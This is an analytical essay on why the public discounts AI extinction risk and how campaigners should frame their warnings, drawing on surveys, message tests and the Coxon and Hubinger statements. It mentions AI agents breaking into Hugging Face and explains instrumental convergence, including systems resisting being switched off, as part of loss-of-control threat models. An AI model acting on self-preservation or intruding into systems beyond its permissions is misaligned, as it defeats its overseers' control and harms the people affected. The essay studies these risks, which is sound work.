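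In a related experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures due to each. The researchers removed three branches from some students' diagrams. Those students should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. So an audience that hears a speaker list "deepfakes, bias, job losses and other risks" will probably not give much thought to the risks left unnamed.

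### Distance, and a machine for reducing it

*Psychological distance* is how remote an event feels in time, space, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think about distant events in the abstract. This would fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate AI risks than existential ones, although the evidence for the immediate risks is also better.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The As-If Machine* that earlier attempts to make risks feel closer had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. They built a program that asks participants about their lives and writes the opening of a story in which a disaster affects them personally. Participants then continue the story for six or seven minutes, while the program suggests phrases they can accept or ignore.

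The researchers tested it in two experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the first, 333 of 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, 298 of 894 wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The rest either read a ready-made story on the same topic or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then answered questions about how close the issue felt and what policies they supported.

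| Outcome and topic | Effect compared with reading a story | Effect compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Policy support, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means the average co-writer felt closer to the issue than about 65% of those who read a story.

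The program made satellite security and science funding feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Neither experiment was about AI. A few years ago, AI catastrophe was probably like satellite security, in that few people had a settled view on it, but after the news of 2026 it may be more like science funding.

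Participants answered straight after writing, so the effects may have faded within a week. The researchers tested the parts of the method together, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from making the story personal. In the first experiment, the ready-made story was about a girl whose doctors had cured her cancer, which differs from a delayed appointment in more than one way.

It would be harder to write such a story about extinction. A participant can imagine an evening without satellites, when his card fails in a restaurant and he can't find the way home, but he wouldn't be alive to experience anything after extinction. Even the satellite attack struck one participant as "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A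 speaker might do better to describe an early stage of a loss of control, such as agents disrupting a hospital's computers, and then explain how it could get worse. The program could also make an invented danger feel close, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, so a listener's sudden feeling that a risk is near is not evidence that it is real.

### Growth that doubles

People tend to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, an error known as *exponential growth bias*. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. After a year, it can do eight-hour tasks. A listener who extends this growth in a straight line adds seven hours a year and expects 22-hour tasks after three years, or just under three working days. But three years contain nine doublings, so the system can do 512-hour tasks, or about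 three months of full-time work. The straight-line forecast is correct at the end of the first year but too low by a factor of about 23 at the end of the third.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes scenarios of rapid progress, such as *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. They cite research showing that even highly educated people who know about the bias still show it. They did not test it on AI forecasts themselves.

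Such a test would have to separate bad arithmetic from doubt. Many things that double for a while stop doubling, so a listener who expects 22-hour tasks may think that progress will slow down. A researcher could tell participants to assume that the doubling continues, then ask for the figure after three years. Those who still answer 22 have made the arithmetic mistake. Those who answer 512 but don't believe it will happen disagree with the speaker about whether the doubling will continue, and a lecture on exponential growth won't change their minds.

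### Death and the self

According to *terror management theory*, people who are reminded of their own death protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and by avoiding or playing down whatever reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect this is why a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention and then lose it. They cite evidence from areas such as cancer care and advertising.

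Their own paper includes an example that fits this theory poorly. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with raising public concern, though it forcefully reminded viewers of death. They explain that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so they could connect the danger to their own lives. If that is right, people can face the thought of mass death when they have something to connect it to.

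Another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. They extend this finding about memory to whether people care about an issue and act on it, which is plausible but goes beyond the original finding. They also tested messages on 1,063 people, but they compared themes such as jobs and extinction, so the results can't show which psychological mechanism was at work.

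People may also not feel that a danger concerns them because they are too optimistic about themselves, as Slovic and colleagues describe. Most people think they drive better than average and are more likely than average to live past 80. The same optimism may explain why many Americans expect AI to destroy jobs but not their own. Extinction, however, would spare nobody. A listener can believe he will escape it only by assuming that it will happen after he is dead, which is one more reason for a speaker to say when he thinks it could happen.

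### What people say themselves

None of these theories depends on asking people why they are unconvinced. Rethink Priorities asked them for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The 2023 statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 new respondents online and categorized the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

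The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. A further 8.8% thought people would keep AI under control, and only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction. The sample was not nationally representative, so these percentages describe the participants rather than American sceptics in general.

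The wording of the statement probably inflated the first figure. It named pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to compare AI with them, and many did. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," though such a person might still support strict rules for AI. Respondents also brought up climate change, and one thought it would make us extinct long before AI could. People who so readily mention nuclear war and environmental collapse don't seem to be avoiding thinking about death. But respondents wouldn't report that they assumed a risk was rare because they couldn't think of an example. As Rethink Priorities points out, people may not know the true reasons for their beliefs.

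The answers seem to date from 2023, since one respondent had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and added, "here we are 39 years later". OpenAI says its agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Does this refute the people who said "not yet"?

The break-in refutes some of the respondents' views. One respondent wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", and another that it was not intelligent enough to make its own decisions. A sceptic could not easily write either sentence today. The break-in also counts against the respondent who thought AI would "only do as programed". But others said only that AI could not yet wipe out humanity, which is far harder than breaking into a company's computers.

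Many respondents then concluded that there was no need to worry now. Rethink Priorities points out that this follows only if they also assume that AI won't soon become dangerous enough and that people would have time to respond if it did. The break-in gives a speaker a reason to question both assumptions, but he still has to make the argument. Finding out whether the objection has become less common would require asking a similar group the same open-ended question again.

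### Weak or unfamiliar arguments

All the psychological explanations assume that the warning deserves more attention than it gets. Trippenbach and colleagues say so openly, describing existential risk as supported by logical analysis and leading experts. But a listener may also be unmoved because he found the argument weak or never heard it properly. AI experts are useful for studying this, since they can't dismiss AI as magic or something from films.

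In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. (*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster.) He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, a system that books flights and a system that designs drugs both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither can do its task once it is off. This is an important step in the argument that people could lose control of AI, because it means that a system could resist its operators even if nobody built it to be hostile.

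Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, but his detailed results do not support that wording.

Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The concern may also have come first, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field himself attended. They knew the ideas and took the risks seriously, so they could have produced part of the correlation on their own. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those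 interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

The experts may also be more familiar with the idea than with its name. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

Field also had each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, because 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

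Some experts gave reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote about the text he had read. Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, because the same reasoning implies that transistors will eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics. A test of exponential growth bias would have to separate this kind of doubt about continued doubling from bad arithmetic. The objection deserves an answer about what might keep progress going, and a speaker who attributes it to bias instead will insult someone who has understood the argument.

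Experts don't divide neatly into believers and sceptics, because some take catastrophic risks seriously but also think the people warning about them exaggerate. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% must have held both views.

A speaker can often find out why a listener isn't taking in a risk by asking him to repeat the argument and say where it goes wrong. If he leaves out the step about the AI's self-preservation, he may never have heard it. If he replies that someone would just pull the plug, they can discuss that premise. If he accepts every step but then turns to a more immediate worry, such as his mortgage, the speaker has more reason to suspect psychological distance.

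## Choosing which harm to put first

A speaker who knows what his listeners fear still has to decide what to say first. He can open with present harms, with catastrophe, or with a present harm from which he argues to a catastrophe. Campaigners who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about this choice, and some critics think that talking about extinction at all does damage.

### Three openings

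One reason to put present harms first is that a speaker can show evidence of them. Waging Nonviolence (2025) recounts how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. People whom AI has already hurt also deserve everyone's attention now. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that legislators won't defy the AI industry until voters care, and that voters will only start to care about harms that already seem relevant to them. The drawback of starting with a present harm is that listeners may want only that harm fixed. Someone who has heard only about facial recognition might ask for a ban on it, which would not stop an AI system from copying itself to a server abroad.

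Speakers who open with catastrophe usually think it matters most, so they are at least telling the audience what they believe. If they are right about its size, even a small chance of it outweighs a lot of ordinary damage, and if it could happen within a few years, there is little time to lead people to it gradually. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words" about what is at stake. The group campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. But speakers who open this way begin with the claim for which they can show the least evidence.

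Linking the two is meant to combine the evidence for one with the importance of the other. Waging Nonviolence argues that protests against particular uses of AI have stayed scattered, whereas the climate movement turned many separate concerns into a single cause. Campaigners can also easily overstate what a vivid case achieved. Waging Nonviolence writes that activists rallied around Williams's arrest and forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before the police arrested Williams in January 2020.

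The harm a speaker starts with needs to come about in a similar way to the risk it introduces. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, which its developer didn't want and failed to catch in testing, a speaker can fairly ask what else the developer might miss in a more powerful system. Deepfakes suit an argument about misuse better than one about loss of control, because a program that makes a fake video is doing what its user wants.

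### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from present harms. If it were true, opening with catastrophe would have this effect even when it convinced people of the risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on individuals.

They ran three experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies, and nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology but not necessarily representative in other ways.

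Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, one about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in how lurid it was.

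Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix several judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance that something happens within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. The third experiment included all three measures.

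| Effect of reading existential headlines on | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

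The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings. The headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously, but when participants in June also rated capability on a ten-point scale, the rise was no longer significant after adjustment. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative values in the other three rows. Only one value there is negative, in May, and it needs closer examination.

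Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if none were true, a test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate would produce about three or four false positives. To account for this, they adjusted their p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. After adjustment, the fall of 0.42 had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A result just above the cutoff is almost as strong as one just below it, so this does not prove there was no effect. The fall was nearly 5% of its scale, which is not trivial compared with the paper's main result, where existential concern rose by 6% to 7% of its scales.

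The better reason to doubt the fall is that the June experiment, which had more people, found a small rise. Even if the fall was real, distraction may not have caused it. Someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity may rate the significance of a biased algorithm as 7 instead of 8 by comparison, without caring any less about bias.

The impact ratings are also odd, because participants in June rated existential and immediate risks about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that human extinction matters no more than false information. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't represent one harm being a million times worse than another, or perhaps participants didn't picture extinction when they read the statement.

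Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, praised the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The result is fairly reassuring for a speaker, since five headlines about extinction are unlikely to make an audience stop worrying about deepfakes. But participants answered right after reading, and years of coverage could have effects that a few minutes of reading don't. They could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, while the distraction hypothesis is about competition for something limited. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings.

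The reported regressions also test for an effect in only one direction. They don't test whether a campaigner who opens with jobs makes people worry less about catastrophe, and the lack of an effect in the direction they do test is no evidence about this.

### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

Evidence that extinction headlines do little harm leaves open whether they are the best way to begin. Trippenbach and colleagues directly compared six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three for each theme, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

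The survey used *best-worst scaling*, also called MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. With 18 messages in the pool, each one appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,540 times in the whole survey.

A message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it as best, minus the percentage in which they chose it as worst. If people saw a message 3,540 times and chose it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, its score would be 34% minus 17%, or 17 points. A message chosen as best and worst equally often scores zero, whether everyone finds it bland or half love it and half hate it.

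This method prevents respondents from calling everything worrying, as they could in the polls. Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores were closer together than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

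These results don't divide neatly into present and future harms. Weapons of mass destruction, among the most catastrophic themes, ranked above inequality and mental health, which people can already see around them. Many of the job losses people fear haven't happened. Whether listeners can picture the harm and who suffers from it may matter more than when it happens.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero. Someone could also write a better message about extinction, although Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the choice of theme mattered more than the wording.

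The test also measures only how the messages compare with each other. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Even if all 18 messages were strong enough to make every reader visit their representative's office, the least popular would still score below zero. The test therefore shows that extinction was less compelling than jobs, but it can't show that extinction was ineffective, as Trippenbach and colleagues conclude.

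The comparison also doesn't show that any message changed what someone believed or did. Nobody measured respondents' views before and after or asked them to sign a petition, and people are not very good at predicting what will move them to act. In the focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore win the comparison without leading anyone to write to Congress. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* sets out a plan by Social Change Lab, a British research group, for experiments that count petition signatures as well as stated intentions.

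The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations ran the test, and its stated purpose is to mobilise the public for policies against AI risk. The paper argues at length that extinction is a poor opening, then presents the survey as validation. But its authors believe the existential danger is real, so they had no reason to want people to be indifferent to it.

The two studies are compatible, because headlines about extinction can slightly raise people's belief in the risk even if people choose a sentence about their children as the message that would make them act.

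### Newspapers, foundations and parliaments

The distraction hypothesis is much more plausible for parliaments, newspapers and foundations, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study, than for survey respondents. A respondent can worry about every harm at once, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, a newspaper has one front page and a foundation has a fixed budget.

The critics' best case is roughly that executives who warn about extinction appear responsible, and politicians invite them to help write the rules. The rules then concern systems that don't exist yet, they argue, which costs the companies little today, while an applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program waits for a law that nobody has time to draft. SB 53 is a good example for the critics, because no single biased decision will ever come near its threshold for a catastrophe. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November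 2023 is another, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with harms to democracy, rights and fairness.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this kind of criticism into a formal argument to check its steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute one of them.

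Swoboda and colleagues dispute both arguments. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics and others with no shares to protect.

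This is a fair reply to anyone who asserts the hypothesis as a fact. It shows that the causal evidence is missing, not that the effect doesn't exist. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check the reasoning.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI in English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They sorted 47,731 effects, from 16,312 articles in 27 countries, into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed in order by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

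Talk of extinction came fifth in a period that includes the 2023 statement, which suggests it had not taken over the news. But Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, and they counted a passing mention the same as a front-page story. They also can't say how much the news would have covered bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

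Governments have differed in whether they address catastrophic dangers alongside other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. The California legislature passed SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots in the same session. The organisers of the British summit said they had chosen their topics because other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with the rest. That explanation is reasonable, but the organisers could be expected to defend their choice.

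Funders do not seem to have stopped supporting work on present harms either, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group a grant of $570,000 over five years. This is only one foundation, and other donors may have moved their money.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still treats the distraction hypothesis as contested. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result against other researchers' argument that documented harms suffer from a lack of visibility, and leaves open what happens to the public agenda, funding and regulators' attention. That seems right. The evidence against the hypothesis is decent for individuals. For institutions it is weak, a couple of examples support the hypothesis, and we can't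 test what would have happened in 2023 without the extinction statement.

### What ControlAI got parliamentarians to sign

ControlAI's work with British politicians suggests that extinction may not be the weakest theme. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it began emailing parliamentarians in December 2024 to ask for meetings, where it talked to them about extinction. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 politicians had signed its statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the Commons or the Lords and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three members of staff had done most of the work. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a briefing, 48.5% went on to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, among the supporters.

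The analysis by lgonza and a co-author compares this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI's rate works out at about 94. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped found. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. The comparison is also loose because some campaigns asked for much less than others.

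The statement the politicians signed is more cautious than the briefings. It first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The signatories then credit specialised AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." Finally, they call on Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. An MP who thinks extinction is far-fetched could honestly sign all of it. The signatures are good evidence that the 125 politicians support regulation and are concerned about security, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to kill people.

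The campaign's leadership fits this reading. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, is leading the campaign through ControlAI. Governments already have ministers, budgets and committees for security threats.

The conversion rate also covers only people who agreed to a meeting. A politician who thought the subject absurd would probably have deleted the email, and the signatories make up about 9% of Britain's parliamentarians. Nobody offered a comparable group of MPs a briefing on jobs or children, so we don't know whether the focus on extinction won their support or whether three persistent people with a clear request would have won it by starting with a different harm.

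Collecting signatures is also far from passing a law. The campaign led to two debates in the Lords, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs sponsored it, and the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

ControlAI's results show that opening with extinction does not always fail. Dozens of politicians with reputations to lose heard about the risk from strangers and then signed a statement that uses the word "extinction" in its first sentence.

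### One opening for lawmakers and another for voters

Lawmakers and voters heard about the risks in different settings, so the evidence doesn't quite show that lawmakers want to hear about extinction and voters want to hear about jobs. The Americans in the message test saw a sentence on a screen beside three rival sentences. The parliamentarians had a conversation in which they could object, ask who else had signed and hear an answer. Voters might respond far better to extinction if they had half an hour with a well-prepared briefer, and an MP who saw only one line about it might pick the sentence about children instead.

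There are still reasons to expect some difference. A legislator's job includes preparing for wars and pandemics that may never come, so it isn't odd to raise a rare disaster with him. He can also do something about it the same day, whereas the truck driver who brought up *Terminator* told his interviewer that he could do nothing. And a politician who sees a former minister on the list of supporters knows that signing won't make him look like a crank.

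Voters matter to lawmakers too, but perhaps less here than campaigners think. ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of thousands of messages from the public. Yet lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced only about 5 to 10 of the signatures.

A proper test would invite randomly chosen legislators to a briefing on security, jobs or extinction, and count how many came and how many signed. Until then, speakers can reasonably vary the order for different audiences while keeping the claims the same. They should assume that a journalist will eventually compare the leaflet with the briefing. A campaign that talks to voters about chatbots and to MPs about extinction will look as if it is hiding something unless each version at least mentions the other subject.

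### Support for one policy used for another

Trippenbach and colleagues openly propose engaging people on everyday harms and then turning that engagement into rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They list safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to such rules, which regulators could then use against larger dangers. They compare this to environmentalism, where worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into one lasting political agenda.

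They admit that this "spillover" may never happen. Parliament might put an age limit on chatbots and consider the matter closed, or the industry might persuade people that the concern was a moral panic.

The plan misleads people only if the policy doesn't help with the harm that won their support. If a mother signs a petition for independent audits because she fears what a chatbot might tell her son, the audits would give her something she wanted. If the auditors also check whether the model can help build a biological weapon, she loses nothing and would probably be glad.

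Putting job losses first is harder to defend, although jobs were the strongest theme. Neither the policies on the list nor an emergency power to shut down data centres would stop an employer from replacing its accounts department with an AI system that is safe, audited, transparent and competent. If a campaigner collects signatures from worried accountants and presents them to a minister as support for such measures, he has misled the accountants about what they were signing for, even if everything he told them was true. He has also misled the minister, who may discover at the next election that these voters wanted something else.

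The same standard applies to people who open with extinction. A company that warns of catastrophe to win rules only large companies can afford to follow is also using fear to serve another purpose, and critics are right to ask about it.

A campaigner can remedy this in one or two sentences by saying that he came to talk about children and chatbots, that he is also worried about losing control of much more powerful systems, and that independent audits would help with both. If he opens with jobs, he can add a proposal that would help people who lose them. Some listeners will support the first half of his case and reject the second, and he should not count them as supporters of both.

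## Turning a vague warning into a claim that can be checked

After choosing a harm, a speaker should make a claim about it that could turn out to be wrong. A vague claim such as "AI could destroy us" gives listeners little reason to change their minds.

### Five parts

A checkable warning states what would happen, by when, how likely it is, what evidence supports it, and what would count against it. The first three stop it from being vague. The evidence lets a listener judge the warning before the deadline, and the last stops the speaker from explaining away every result afterwards.

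The developer in the earlier example, who warned that a new model "could pose serious dangers to power grids", could instead say, "I think there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 someone using AI will cut off electricity to at least 100,000 people for a day. I think so because our model shut down a replica of a grid in 9 of 20 attempts. If outside testers try the same model on the control systems of real grids and fail, I'll lower my figure to 5%." He may be wrong about any of this, but other people can check, and he has not told an attacker how to shut down a grid.

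Many prominent warnings have only some of these parts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The number is exact, but the outcome is so vague that nobody could tell whether it had happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her percentage describes how close the break-in came to a takeover rather than the chance of one, and it is hard to say what 60% of the way would look like. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said he expected people to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment (getting AI systems to pursue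 what people intend). A conditional warning like this can be checked only if the condition is met and people have agreed beforehand on what "more robust" means.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (LBC, *'They're gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

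That sentence is about what other people believe, and Coxon did not attach a probability to it. Journalists soon reported it as his own forecast, as in the title of Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), a commentary in Fortune. The title also gives the deadline as 2030, although "the end of the decade" could mean the last day of 2029 or of 2030.

Coxon's main reason was that both companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.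 He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they could not outsmart people to that degree. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about what people there believed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His reason was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up that Queally (2026) quotes, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly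 builds better AI. Anthropic had said this was happening faster than it had expected.

On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that "it could end in human extinction". He therefore put loss of control above 50% but gave no figure for extinction. *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (The Korea Times, 2026) summarizes his view as being that humanity more likely than not "could lose control", which is a much weaker claim.

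| | Coxon's thread, September | Hubinger's posts, September | Coxon's testimony, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen | AI kills everyone | AI kills everyone | People lose control of AI, perhaps followed by extinction |
| By when | End of the decade | Within ten years | No date |
| How likely | "Could" | More than 10% | Loss of control above 50%, extinction "could" follow |
| On what evidence | Rapid progress, the race between companies, colleagues' private fears | No plan for aligning superintelligence, faster self-improvement than expected | No known way to stop models developing their own goals, the Hugging Face break-in |
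| What would count against it | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Coxon's September sentence is fairly easy to check because it is about beliefs that people hold now. According to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. An outside pollster could test both statements within weeks by surveying employees anonymously. If most of them put the chance of extinction by 2030 below one in a thousand, Coxon would have misled people about his colleagues, whatever AI does later.

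Forlini criticised Coxon's thread as vague and without proof. She wanted emails, screenshots and examples of executives ignoring warning signs, as well as proposals for legislation. The evidence would have helped people judge his charge that the companies are irresponsible, but even damning emails would not have shown how likely extinction is. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable, but proposing a remedy does not make the claim about extinction easier to check.

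### Rewriting one claim

Hubinger's claim needs the least work, since it already has an event, a period and a number. Someone with his views could put it like this:

- *What:* AI systems that nobody can stop kill everyone, or all but a few thousand people.
- *By when:* 9 September 2036.
- *How likely:* About 15%. This is my own judgement, and I could defend anything from 10% to 25%.
- *On what evidence:* AI does more and more of the work of building AI, and nobody has shown how to control a system much more capable than people. The models we have today are not capable enough to do this.
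- *What would count against it:* If people still do most of the work of designing new models at the end of 2028, I'll go down to 5%. I'll also go down to 5% if outside researchers find a control method that keeps working on much more capable models.

The ten-year period, the 10% minimum, the low risk from present models and the general reasons come from Hubinger. The rest is an illustration. The range matters because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 95%, which would justify very different policies.

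The reference to today's models also matters, because without it critics may have to guess which danger a claim is about. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that current methods can lead to superintelligence, guessed that by "AI" Hubinger meant the kind of agent involved in the summer's hacking attacks, which runs for days without supervision, has hacking tools and lacks the usual safety checks. He proposed that companies stop developing such agents, which he thought would cost them almost nothing. But Hubinger's follow-up was about superintelligence, so Newport had proposed a remedy for a different danger.

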